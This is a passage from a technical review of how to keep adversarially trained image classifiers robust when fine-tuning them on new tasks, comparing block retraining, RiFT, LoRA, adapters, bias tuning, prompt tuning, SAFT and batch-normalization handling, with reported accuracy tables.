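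On ImageNet, the backbone had 59.05% clean and about 27% robust accuracy, so Shafahi and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 model as keeping most of its robustness. The loss is larger when measured by the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack, which fell from about 46% on ImageNet to 26% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy looks close to the original partly because CIFAR-10 is an easier task.

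A larger head does not recover the lost clean accuracy. With the robust ImageNet backbone, a linear head classified only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images correctly, which suggested the head was too simple. Shafahi and colleagues tried deeper heads, which fit the training images completely but did not improve accuracy on held-out images. Adding more layers lowered held-out accuracy slightly through overfitting. Dropout and batch normalization in the head helped a little.

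The deeper heads therefore kept the backbone's robustness but did not improve clean accuracy, possibly because the final features have lost information that the new task needs and no head can restore it. Earlier blocks receive inputs that have lost less of this information, so retraining them could improve clean accuracy more.

### What happens as more blocks are retrained

Shafahi and colleagues first looked at retraining without changing the dataset. They divided adversarially trained Wide-ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks. They randomly reinitialized the last k blocks and trained them on clean images for 20,000 steps, keeping the rest frozen, and repeated this for increasing values of k.

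In one study, retraining only the final linear layer and the batch-normalization block before it left robust accuracy under PGD-20 slightly above the original networks' 45.84% on CIFAR-10 and 22.76% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy dropped suddenly as more blocks were unfrozen. The study concluded that most of a network's robustness comes from its deep features, and its transfer experiments either froze the whole backbone or fine-tuned all of it.

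Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, ran the experiment on new datasets and found a different curve. They transferred one Wide-ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and a smaller one from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, fine-tuning the last k blocks on clean images. Training only the head gave low clean and robust accuracy. Training the last few blocks as well raised both. As more blocks were trained, clean accuracy kept rising, but robust accuracy soon fell and ended near zero.

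Their figures for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, under PGD-100 at 8/255, cover the peak of the curve and the start of its decline. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Retrained blocks | Clean | Robust | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 83.22% | 25.23% | 30% |
| Last 6 | 86.92% | 25.38% | 29% |
| Last 8 | 90.82% | 18.54% | 20% |

Retraining six blocks instead of four added 3.7 points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy practically unchanged. Retraining eight added another 3.9 points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 6.8 points. The surviving share was already slightly lower at six blocks, where higher clean accuracy made up for it, but by eight blocks it had fallen too far for the clean accuracy gain to offset.

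The two experiments produced different curves mainly because clean accuracy had more room to rise in one than in the other. On the source dataset, the features already suit the classes. The robust CIFAR-10 network starts at 87.25% clean accuracy, and ordinary training of the whole network reaches 95.01%, so retraining can add only about eight points while it damages robustness. On a new dataset, a linear head may start near 70%, and the first few retrained blocks can add more than ten points. Chen and colleagues also attribute the initial rise in robust accuracy to better clean accuracy. The starting weights may also contribute to the difference. Shafahi and colleagues restarted the retrained blocks from random weights, whereas Chen and colleagues started from the robust weights, which may preserve some stability in those blocks.

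The margin bound helps explain the collapse. Once some blocks are trainable, the frozen part limits only how far the features entering them can move, and each retrained block can enlarge that movement. Because the enlargement factors multiply, four blocks that each enlarge the movement by up to 1.5 times could enlarge it about 5 times in total, and eight blocks about 26 times. This is a worst case, and real blocks may enlarge it much less, but clean training does not penalize large factors. CARTL, the method proposed by Chen and colleagues, therefore constrains both the frozen and the retrained layers.

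The best number of blocks to retrain depends on the dataset and the network. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, retraining six blocks instead of five raised clean accuracy from 92.10% to 94.86% but lowered robust accuracy from 14.16% to 11.52%. Robust accuracy was already past its peak at a number of blocks that still worked well for the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. These runs also froze parts of the batch normalization, which helped preserve robustness, so the figures will probably differ if those parts are left trainable.

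The choice of backbone can matter more than the number of retrained blocks. Nern and colleagues transferred a different robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 with linear probing alone and got 42.2% robust accuracy, while Chen and colleagues' highest result was 25%. Nern and colleagues used PGD-20 instead of PGD-100, but that is unlikely to account for a 17-point gap. Their clean accuracy, however, was 16 points lower than Chen and colleagues got with six retrained blocks.

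Retraining a few blocks can be a good choice even when robustness doesn't matter. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* fine-tuned robust ImageNet models on random samples of several target datasets. Retraining one or three convolutional blocks worked better on the target data than retraining none or nine.

### How to choose the number of blocks

Chen and colleagues left the search for the best number to future work. Their curve suggests a simple procedure, with every choice made on validation images:

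1. Measure how far PGD can move the frozen backbone's features on a few hundred source images and as many new ones. If the average distance is many times larger on the new images, freezing may protect very little, and full fine-tuning belongs in the comparison.
2. Train the head alone and record clean and robust accuracy, running PGD with both the cross-entropy and the CW loss.
3. Train the head together with the last 2, 4, 6 and 8 blocks in separate runs. Start each run from the original backbone, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, so that only the number of blocks differs. Stop adding blocks once robust accuracy has fallen by clearly more than its standard error.
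4. Try the numbers between the best setting and its neighbours.
5. Discard any setting that another one beats on both measures. From the rest, take the one with the highest robust accuracy among those that reach the clean accuracy the application needs.
6. Repeat the chosen setting with two more random seeds, then run AutoAttack on the test images.

Based on Chen and colleagues' results, someone who needs 85% clean accuracy would retrain six blocks, since retraining only four falls short of that accuracy and gives no more robustness. Someone who needs 90% would have to retrain eight and either lose nearly seven points of robust accuracy or use a method that protects the retrained blocks.

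The search requires several training runs, but all use clean images. Adversarial fine-tuning with PGD-7 takes about eight forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with one for clean training. Five clean runs should therefore take less compute than one adversarial run of the same length, not counting the attacks used for evaluation. Freezing blocks also shortens the backward pass, because gradients only need to reach the earliest trainable block.

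### Retraining only the least critical layer

*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RiFT, which tests each layer to find one whose weights can change without much effect on robustness, then retrains only that layer. By contrast, retraining a set number of blocks counted back from the output assumes that the last layers are the safest to change.

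The score for layer i is the largest increase in adversarial loss R that a limited change to the layer's weights θᵢ can cause:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\le\rho\|\theta_i\|} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta)$$

MRC stands for module robust criticality, and ρ is 0.1, so the change may be up to a tenth of the size of the layer's weights. Computing MRC exactly would mean searching for the worst images and the worst weights together. Zhu and colleagues simplify this by generating PGD-10 examples once, against the original model, and keeping them fixed while they take up to ten steps of gradient ascent on one layer's weights. The other layers stay frozen.

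The scores varied widely across layers in a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The worst weight change to one convolution in the second of its four stages raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to another in the last stage raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to almost zero.

RiFT then trains the lowest-scoring layer on clean images for ten epochs and blends the result with the original weights:

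$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

It selects the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The chosen α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9. By definition, the MRC score is an upper bound on the damage from any weight change up to the size ρ allows. Fine-tuning does not keep weight changes within that size, so in practice the blending step protects robustness.

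Across three networks and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), clean accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.53 points, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 changed by between −0.02 and +0.10 points. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, and its robust accuracy went from 53.63% to 53.65%. Robust accuracy stayed nearly constant partly because the rule for choosing α excludes values that cause a larger loss.

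It is less clear how much the choice of layer contributed. On the same network, fine-tuning all layers gave 83.56% clean and 52.66% robust accuracy, fine-tuning only the last layer gave 83.35% and 52.75%, and fine-tuning only the most critical layer gave 83.36% and 52.48%. Retraining the least critical layer preserved about one more point of robust accuracy than the other three options. But those three results fall further below the original than the rule for α allows, so they probably come from models to which that rule wasn't applied, and the comparison may overstate the benefit. Retraining more low-scoring layers did not help. Robust accuracy was 52.47% with two, probably because the scores measure each layer separately and don't account for how changes to several layers combine.

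Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on clean images from its own training dataset and evaluated it on that dataset and corrupted versions of it, so they did not test RiFT on a new task. A new task would first need a new head, since the layer scores and the blended model are of little use with a head for the wrong classes. One could train the head by linear probing, score the layers on the new images and then apply RiFT. The gains might differ considerably, because the backbone would also have to learn new classes.

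The low score of an early layer need not contradict the advice to retrain from the output end, because the two experiments measure different things. MRC measures the effect of the most harmful change to a single layer while all later layers stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that helps on clean images, and the later layers can adapt. Zhu and colleagues note that fine-tuning a layer with a high score does not necessarily reduce robustness. For a new task, the block-by-block curve is more direct evidence than the MRC scores.

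### Robust transformers

The block-by-block experiments used convolutional networks, and the evidence for transformers is less direct. Hua and colleagues' Caltech-256 baselines for a Swin transformer cover only the two extremes: freezing the backbone kept much of the robustness, and clean fine-tuning of every layer left almost none. These baselines don't show how many layers can be retrained before robustness starts to fall.

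*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP, a model that matches images with text, step by step with those of adversarially fine-tuned versions. Robustness stopped improving after the first few replacements, which covered the embedding layer, where image patches become vectors, and the first attention block. This supports freezing the earliest layers of a robust transformer and suggests that many later ones might be safe to retrain. But the experiment did not fine-tune the combined model on a new task, where clean training could make the later layers amplify small differences.

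The best weights to update may also depend on the task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer and found that updating only the bias terms gave one of the better trade-offs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while small modules in the attention layers did better on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. That backbone had no robustness to preserve, so the ranking may not apply to a robust one.

At the extreme, a model can adapt without changing any weights, using only examples in its input. Kumano analysed an idealized version of this in October 2026, in which an adversarially pretrained linear transformer approaches the best possible robust accuracy as it gets more pretraining tasks and more clean examples in its input. In a small test with ordinary softmax attention on two-class problems from unseen Caltech-256 classes, adversarial pretraining gave 74.6% clean and 62.4% robust accuracy, compared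 with 78.0% and 23.8% for standard pretraining. Whether this works at the scale of modern pretrained models is unknown.

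## Adapters, LoRA and other small updates on a frozen robust backbone

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes almost the whole backbone and trains a small number of parameters spread through it, often 2% of the total or less. People use it mainly to save memory and storage, but it also appeals for robust backbones because it leaves the adversarially trained weight matrices unchanged. However, when fine-tuned on clean images, most PEFT methods lose nearly as much robustness as full fine-tuning. They keep much more of it when trained on adversarial examples, provided the backbone was already robust.

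### What each method trains

Most of the experiments use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and pass the tokens through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. ViT-B, a common size, has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per token.

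The attention layer multiplies each token by several weight matrices, which produce its "query", "key" and "value". LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes such a matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$h = W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here x is the input token and h is the output. In ViT-B, W₀ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. A has r rows and 768 columns, and B has 768 rows and r columns, so at rank r = 16 they have 2 × 16 × 768 = 24,576 entries together, or 4.2% of the number in W₀. The constant α sets the scale of the update. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the original. A must start with nonzero values, because the gradient of each matrix contains the other as a factor, and if both started at zero, neither would ever change.

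An adapter is a small network inserted after the feed-forward part of each block. It compresses each token, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the token. Bias tuning updates only the network's existing biases, the constants that layers add after multiplying by their weights. Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds a few learned tokens to the image tokens at the input of every block.

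Hua and colleagues compared these four methods with full fine-tuning and linear probing. They applied rank-16 LoRA to the query and value matrices only, set the adapters' compression to eightfold, and used ten prompt tokens per block. For ViT-B, these settings give the following values.

| Method | What it trains besides the head | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | About 86 million |
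| Adapter | One small network per block | 1.8 million |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices beside each query and value matrix | 0.59 million |
| Bias tuning | The existing bias terms | 0.10 million |
| VPT | Ten tokens per block | 0.09 million |
| Linear probing | Nothing | 0 |

### Why frozen weights do not freeze the features

A frozen backbone protects a linear head because an attack can move the features only by a limited distance, which training the head does not change. A module inside the backbone does change that distance. For a LoRA layer, the effect of adding a perturbation δ to the layer's input is

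$$h(x+\delta)-h(x)=W_0\delta+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\delta$$

The term W₀δ is the robust backbone's original response. The other term is new, and clean training does not limit its size. The low rank restricts how many directions the update can affect but not how strongly it affects them.

An update can damage robustness by amplifying a single direction. Suppose W₀ preserves the length of every perturbation, and the update adds nine times the perturbation's component along one direction. A perturbation exactly along that direction becomes ten times as long, while a random perturbation in 768 dimensions grows by only about 6%, because little of it lies along that direction. The layer would therefore look stable in a test with random noise, but a gradient-based attack would find the weak direction. Training on clean data tends to amplify a direction in this way when it carries a fragile feature that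 helps predict the class.

Bias tuning works differently, since a constant added to both h(x + δ) and h(x) cancels in the subtraction. The damage comes from the nonlinear function that follows. For example, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input might have an input of −1 for some image. A perturbation that moves the input by 0.5 either way has no effect on the output. If training raises the bias by 2, the input becomes 1, and the same perturbation now moves the output between 0.5 and 1.5, so it reaches later layers even though no weight has changed.

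Prompt tokens change what the attention layers mix together. Hua and colleagues point out that even all-zero prompts alter the output, because the softmax inside attention gives every token some weight. Whichever method is used, any measurement of feature stability made on the original backbone needs repeating after fine-tuning, with the trained modules in place.

### What survives clean fine-tuning

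Hua and colleagues ran all six methods on a robust ViT-B and a robust Swin-B, a transformer of similar size that computes attention within local windows. Both backbones were adversarially trained on ImageNet with PGD-3 at 4/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, both measured after fine-tuning on clean images.

| Method | ViT-B, Caltech-256 | Swin-B, Caltech-256 | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 |
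|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80.02 / 6.41 | 87.89 / 0.16 | 97.58 / 9.57 | 98.66 / 0.92 |
| Adapter | 85.59 / 9.65 | 87.35 / 3.90 | 97.65 / 8.15 | 98.68 / 4.26 |
| LoRA | 84.85 / 6.49 | 87.24 / 1.49 | 97.80 / 21.58 | 98.49 / 13.51 |
| Bias tuning | 86.66 / 4.09 | 88.49 / 0.79 | 97.95 / 9.35 | 98.80 / 7.06 |
| VPT | 85.27 / 8.96 | 86.61 / 11.50 | 97.51 / 10.22 | 98.39 / 14.62 |
| Linear probing | 82.85 / 32.72 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 89.57 / 19.87 | 90.33 / 21.91 |

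On Caltech-256, linear probing's robust accuracy is 23 points higher than the next best method's with ViT-B and 36 points higher with Swin-B. It loses less than four points of clean accuracy with either backbone. Updating only a few parameters does not guarantee robustness. Bias tuning changed about 0.1% of the backbone's parameters, yet Swin-B's robust accuracy ended below 1%.

On CIFAR-10, linear probing's advantage in robust accuracy mostly disappears. With Swin-B, it still leads by seven points but trails by eight in clean accuracy. With ViT-B, LoRA is better on both measures. Its predictions are no more stable there, since 22% of correct predictions survive the attack under both methods, but LoRA has more correct predictions to begin with. Hua and colleagues attribute linear probing's weaker result on CIFAR-10 to its inability to adapt features that fit the new images poorly.

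These results give only one point per method on the trade-off curve. The rank and the number of prompts were the same for every dataset, and a smaller update might have kept more robustness. Testing this with LoRA takes little compute, because the factor α/r can be lowered after training. A single run gives several points if the model is tested at a quarter, half and three quarters of the trained update. It is unclear whether any of them would beat linear probing, because the head was trained for the full update and may need a short retraining at each setting.

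A more cautious alternative is to learn a change to the input image. In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a pattern of pixel values to add to every image, while freezing both the backbone and its original ImageNet head. A fixed rule assigns one ImageNet class to each new class. Because the network is frozen, the pattern can affect robustness only by moving images to parts of the input space where the network is more stable or less stable. With three robust ImageNet models, the prompted classifiers kept some robustness on flowers, house numbers and textures, while those built on an ordinary model kept none. But clean accuracy was lower than with the ordinary model, and robustness was measured with a single-gradient-step attack, which overstates robust accuracy.

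Their remedy for the low clean accuracy is to merge the ImageNet classes into groups before assigning them to new classes, using the highest score in each group. This should not make the scores less stable, because if an attack can change each class score by at most some amount, it can change the highest score in a group by at most the same amount. But the margins between groups may be smaller than those between the original classes, so the robust accuracy has to be measured again.

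### Adversarial fine-tuning with small modules

The same modules give different results when trained on adversarial examples. Hua and colleagues used PGD-7 at 8/255 and a randomly initialized head, and chose the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method on validation images. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, the four methods that add modules or tune biases reached 49.6–50.7% robust accuracy with ViT-B, compared with 44.2% for full fine-tuning and 42.0% for linear probing. With Swin-B, these four methods were within about a percentage point of full fine-tuning's 54.1%, while linear probing reached 45.9%.

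They then extended the Swin-B comparison to CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. The last two columns below leave out Stanford Dogs.

| Method | Clean, five datasets | PGD-10, five datasets | AutoAttack, five datasets | Clean, without Dogs | PGD-10, without Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.28% | 40.04% | 48.3% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Adapter | 77.94% | 42.43% | 51.1% | 75.4% | 42.5% |
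| LoRA | 77.68% | 42.17% | 50.6% | 75.9% | 42.9% |
| Bias tuning | 79.07% | 43.74% | 52.5% | 77.0% | 44.0% |
| VPT | 78.13% | 43.12% | 51.2% | 76.1% | 43.1% |
| Linear probing | 79.01% | 37.45% | 44.9% | 75.9% | 35.4% |

(The AutoAttack averages are higher than the PGD-10 ones because they use a budget of 4/255 on the three datasets with larger images.)

Bias tuning has the best average on every measure, beating full fine-tuning by 2.8 points in clean accuracy and 3.7 points under PGD-10. Nearly all of that lead comes from Stanford Dogs, where full fine-tuning did very badly. On the other four datasets, the two methods have nearly the same robust accuracy, and full fine-tuning has two points more clean accuracy. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet photographs, so the backbone already had good features for it, and full fine-tuning from a random head probably damaged them. Training the head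 first removes most of that deficit. The case for bias tuning is therefore strongest when the new images resemble the source data or memory is limited, and weaker for robustness in general.

Adversarial linear probing also depends heavily on the dataset. It had the highest PGD-10 accuracy of the six methods on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs but was about 20 points behind the others on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues found a way to predict this from clean training alone. They measured how far linear probing falls short of full fine-tuning in clean accuracy, as a fraction of full fine-tuning's accuracy:

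$$\text{clean gap}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy of linear probing}-\text{clean accuracy of full fine-tuning}}{\text{clean accuracy of full fine-tuning}}$$

The corresponding robust gap is the robust accuracy of adversarial linear probing minus that of adversarial full fine-tuning. With Swin-B, the clean gap is −3% and the robust gap is +11% on Caltech-256, while on CIFAR-10 the clean gap is −8% and the robust gap is −37%. Across 51 models and five datasets, the two gaps had a correlation of 0.896. This correlation overstates the evidence because each linear probing run was paired with every full fine-tuning run on the same dataset, so the points are not independent. Still, both clean runs are worth training as baselines anyway, and if linear probing comes within a few percent of full fine-tuning on clean images, it makes sense to try adversarial linear probing before any larger update.

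### How much of the robustness comes from the backbone

To estimate how much robustness comes from the backbone and how much fine-tuning adds, Hua and colleagues compared each method's robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning with its robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. The first figure divided by the second estimates the inherited share. The table gives this share for Swin-B on Caltech-256, along with the result of applying the same adversarial fine-tuning to an ordinary ImageNet backbone.

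| Method | Robust backbone, adversarial fine-tuning | Inherited share | Ordinary backbone, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 49.13% | 0.3% | 34.77% |
| Adapter | 52.73% | 7% | 10.27% |
| LoRA | 50.25% | 3% | 0.28% |
| Bias tuning | 52.43% | 2% | 1.44% |
| VPT | 53.07% | 22% | 18.36% |
| Linear probing | 54.47% | 86% | 0.60% |

By this estimate, linear probing inherits most of its robustness from the backbone, while every other method gets most of its robustness from adversarial fine-tuning. The inherited share varies with the data and the network. On CIFAR-10 with Swin-B, it falls to 59% for linear probing and rises to 24% for LoRA.

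The inherited share predicts how much robustness remains after fine-tuning only on clean images, but it is a poor guide to how much the backbone matters in adversarial fine-tuning. Bias tuning has an inherited share of only 2%, yet adversarial bias tuning reaches 52.43% robust accuracy on the robust backbone and 1.44% on an ordinary one. The robust backbone's stable features evidently make the adversarial training possible, even though clean training of the same parameters would have destroyed their benefit.

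### When the backbone was never robust

None of the PEFT methods reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from an ordinary ViT-B or Swin-B backbone. Full fine-tuning reached 25.91% and 34.77% respectively, because it can rebuild the features, which the small modules apparently cannot do. PEFT did less badly on CIFAR-10, where LoRA reached about 48% robust accuracy with both ordinary backbones, compared with about 56–57% with the robust ones.

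A larger pretraining dataset did not help. Hua and colleagues repeated the ViT-B experiments with CLIP, pretrained on about two billion image-caption pairs. On Caltech-256, no method, including full fine-tuning, exceeded 7% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 45.26%, lower than with the ordinary ImageNet backbone. They conclude that a smaller robust backbone is a better starting point than a larger ordinary one.

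Some of these runs never learned the task. LoRA on the ordinary Swin-B, for example, ended with 0.29% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, no better than guessing among 257 classes. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* attributes this kind of failure to full-strength attacks at the start of training. With the attack budget fixed at 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech-256 and until after epoch 30 on a dataset of aircraft types, which left little time to learn the classes.

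The remedy is to start training on clean images and steadily raise the perturbation budget to its target. With full fine-tuning of a CLIP transformer, this schedule raised clean accuracy on Caltech-256 from 31.91% to 74.83%, and robust accuracy at 4/255 from 15.49% to 46.64%. CLIP's poor results in the six-method comparison therefore reflect the training schedule as much as the backbone.

Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, applied a similar idea to LoRA modules on CLIP, using only four training images per class. Training against fixed-strength PGD left clean accuracy at only 4.80% on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. DAC-LoRA instead stops each attack early at first and lets it run longer as training goes on. This gave 81.98% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 44.45% at a budget of 2/255 and 27.45% at 8/255. LoRA can evidently add some robustness to an ordinary backbone if the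 attacks start weak, but nobody has yet shown that the result can match a robust backbone under the same conditions.

Other work also uses small modules to add robustness rather than preserve what a model already has. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adversarially trains LoRA modules on CLIP, and Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, do the same for language models that must handle misspelled or reordered text. Neither paper covers how to keep the robustness of an adversarially trained image model.

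The need for a robust backbone is clearest with PEFT and less general with full fine-tuning, where ordinary backbones can be more competitive. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranked many combinations of backbone and training loss after five epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning. Medium-sized robust networks took the top three places overall, but among the large networks, an ordinary ViT-B and a CLIP network both ranked above the best robust one.

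### What trade-off curves on an ordinary backbone can tell

Li and colleagues tracked seven methods during training: full fine-tuning, linear probing, bias tuning, LoRA, ordinary adapters, Compacter and (IA)³. Compacter is an adapter that builds its matrices from much smaller ones, and (IA)³ learns factors that scale the activations inside each block. The researchers used five datasets to measure adversarial robustness and a sixth to test how the models handle changes of style, such as sketches. They trained 231 models and ran about 2,100 adversarial evaluations.

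The study used a ViT-B with only ordinary pretraining, on a larger version of ImageNet with some 21,800 classes. It measures how much resistance to very weak attacks appears and disappears while an ordinary network adapts, so it cannot show which method best preserves robustness. It leaves adversarially trained models to future work.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly steady while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points, so stopping a little early could preserve a good deal of robustness. The table gives the area under each method's Pareto frontier.

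| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

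Li and colleagues conclude that bias tuning suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. The first claim is convincing, because bias tuning wins clearly on the two CIFAR datasets, but Compacter leads it by only 0.01 on each of the other three, which could easily be noise. They also report Compacter's area as 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256 and 24% above it on Stanford Dogs, but according to the areas in their table, the two percentages are swapped.

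Linear probing has the smallest area on three of the five datasets and is near the bottom on the other two. One of those is Caltech-256, where it did best in the clean comparison on robust backbones. These results are compatible because freezing preserves the backbone's existing features, which are stable in a robust backbone but fragile in an ordinary one.

A small mathematical model accompanies the experiments. It considers a linear classifier that adds up d weakly predictive features, each with average strength η, after fine-tuning has increased the weights of k of them. To reach 99% accuracy, it gives the requirement

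$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

so updating more weights would let the classifier rely on weaker and more fragile features. But the derivation counts the k updated features as if they were new, independent ones. If fine-tuning updates all d features, the model doubles every weight, which changes no prediction, so the required strength cannot have fallen. The formula is therefore no reason to expect that fewer trainable parameters mean more robustness, and the bias-tuning results on robust backbones are direct evidence against it.

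### Choosing individual weights by their adversarial gradients

LoRA and adapters fix in advance where the updates go. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, let the data decide, with a method called SAFT that trains a scattered selection of the existing weights. It starts with one epoch of adversarial training, during which it records how large the gradient of each weight θᵢ is on average:

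$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\nabla_{\theta_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right|\right]$$

SAFT then selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores from the attention and feed-forward matrices. This selection stays fixed, and adversarial training updates only these weights. In a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. SAFT actually trained 3.6–4.8% of each model's parameters.

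All the backbones were ordinary ImageNet models and had 0% robust accuracy after clean training on the new task. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, after adversarial fine-tuning.

| Backbone and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 / 40.53 | 75.57 / 34.97 | 78.13 / 38.47 |
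| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 / 35.92 | 67.29 / 29.85 | 67.37 / 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| ViT-B, Tiny ImageNet | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT has two to nine points higher robust accuracy than LoRA in every row, with fewer trainable parameters. Its robust accuracy is within three points of full fine-tuning, and in one row it is higher by less than the standard error. Its clean accuracy is consistently lower than with full fine-tuning. SAFT uses somewhat less memory than full fine-tuning, but its training steps are no faster because it still computes every gradient.

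Accuracy depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues chose which weights to train. Choosing them by their gradients on clean images gave 54.33% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25.36% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while choosing the same number by adversarial gradients gave 82.55% and 44.41%. The exact selection seems less important. By epoch 10, recalculating the selection would have replaced over 40% of the weights, yet training the original ones still worked. Selecting only 1% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by less than a point.

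The advantage over LoRA is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues describe a single initial learning rate of 0.04, whereas in the six-method comparison the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, and the values that worked well were often very different. DoRA, a LoRA variant that stores the size of the pretrained weights separately and uses the low-rank matrices only to change their direction, also closed more than half of LoRA's gap to SAFT in robust accuracy on ViT-B.

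A robust backbone may matter more than the choice between LoRA and SAFT. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, SAFT reached 44.41% accuracy under PGD-20, while Hua and colleagues reached 56.28% under PGD-10 with ordinary LoRA on a robust backbone. The difference in attack steps is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap, although the image resolution also differed.

SAFT's scores identify the weights that adversarial training would change most in an ordinary network. In a robust backbone, the same scores might show which weights to freeze while clean fine-tuning updates the rest, much as RiFT retrains only the least critical layer. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and it may not preserve robustness. In the experiments with clean LoRA and bias tuning, most of the robustness disappeared even though every original weight matrix stayed fixed.

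## Handling batch-normalization statistics and parameters

Most convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them using means and variances measured on the training images. Because these statistics are not weights, freezing a backbone's weights does not keep them fixed, and fine-tuning can silently replace them with values from the new dataset. In the one study that tested this separately during clean fine-tuning, keeping the source statistics raised robust accuracy in all four transfers, by half a point to more than eight points. In one transfer, it also lowered clean accuracy by more than three points.

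### What a batch-normalization layer stores

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015, mainly to speed up training. For a value x in one channel, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+b$$

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and shift b are the affine parameters, which gradient descent trains like any other weight. In training mode, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the current batch. In evaluation mode, the layer uses stored values instead, called the running statistics. Every batch that passes through in training mode updates them:

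$$\mu_{\text{stored}}\leftarrow(1-m)\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+m\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

The variance follows the same rule, and m is usually 0.1. Each batch then multiplies the source data's contribution by 0.9, so less than 1% remains after 44 batches. CUB-200 has 5,994 training images, or 47 batches of 128, so one epoch on even this small dataset replaces the source statistics almost completely.

In PyTorch, turning off gradients for a batch-normalization layer stops updates to γ and b but not to the running statistics, which have no gradients and change whenever the layer processes images in training mode. Calling `eval()` on the frozen batch-normalization layers keeps these statistics fixed. Calling `train()` on the whole model switches the layers back to training mode, and many training loops do this at the start of every epoch, so `eval()` has to be called on them again each time. Setting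 m to zero also preserves the stored values, but the layer still normalizes with the current batch during training, so the head learns from different features than it receives at test time. Saving the stored means before training and comparing them afterwards shows whether they changed.

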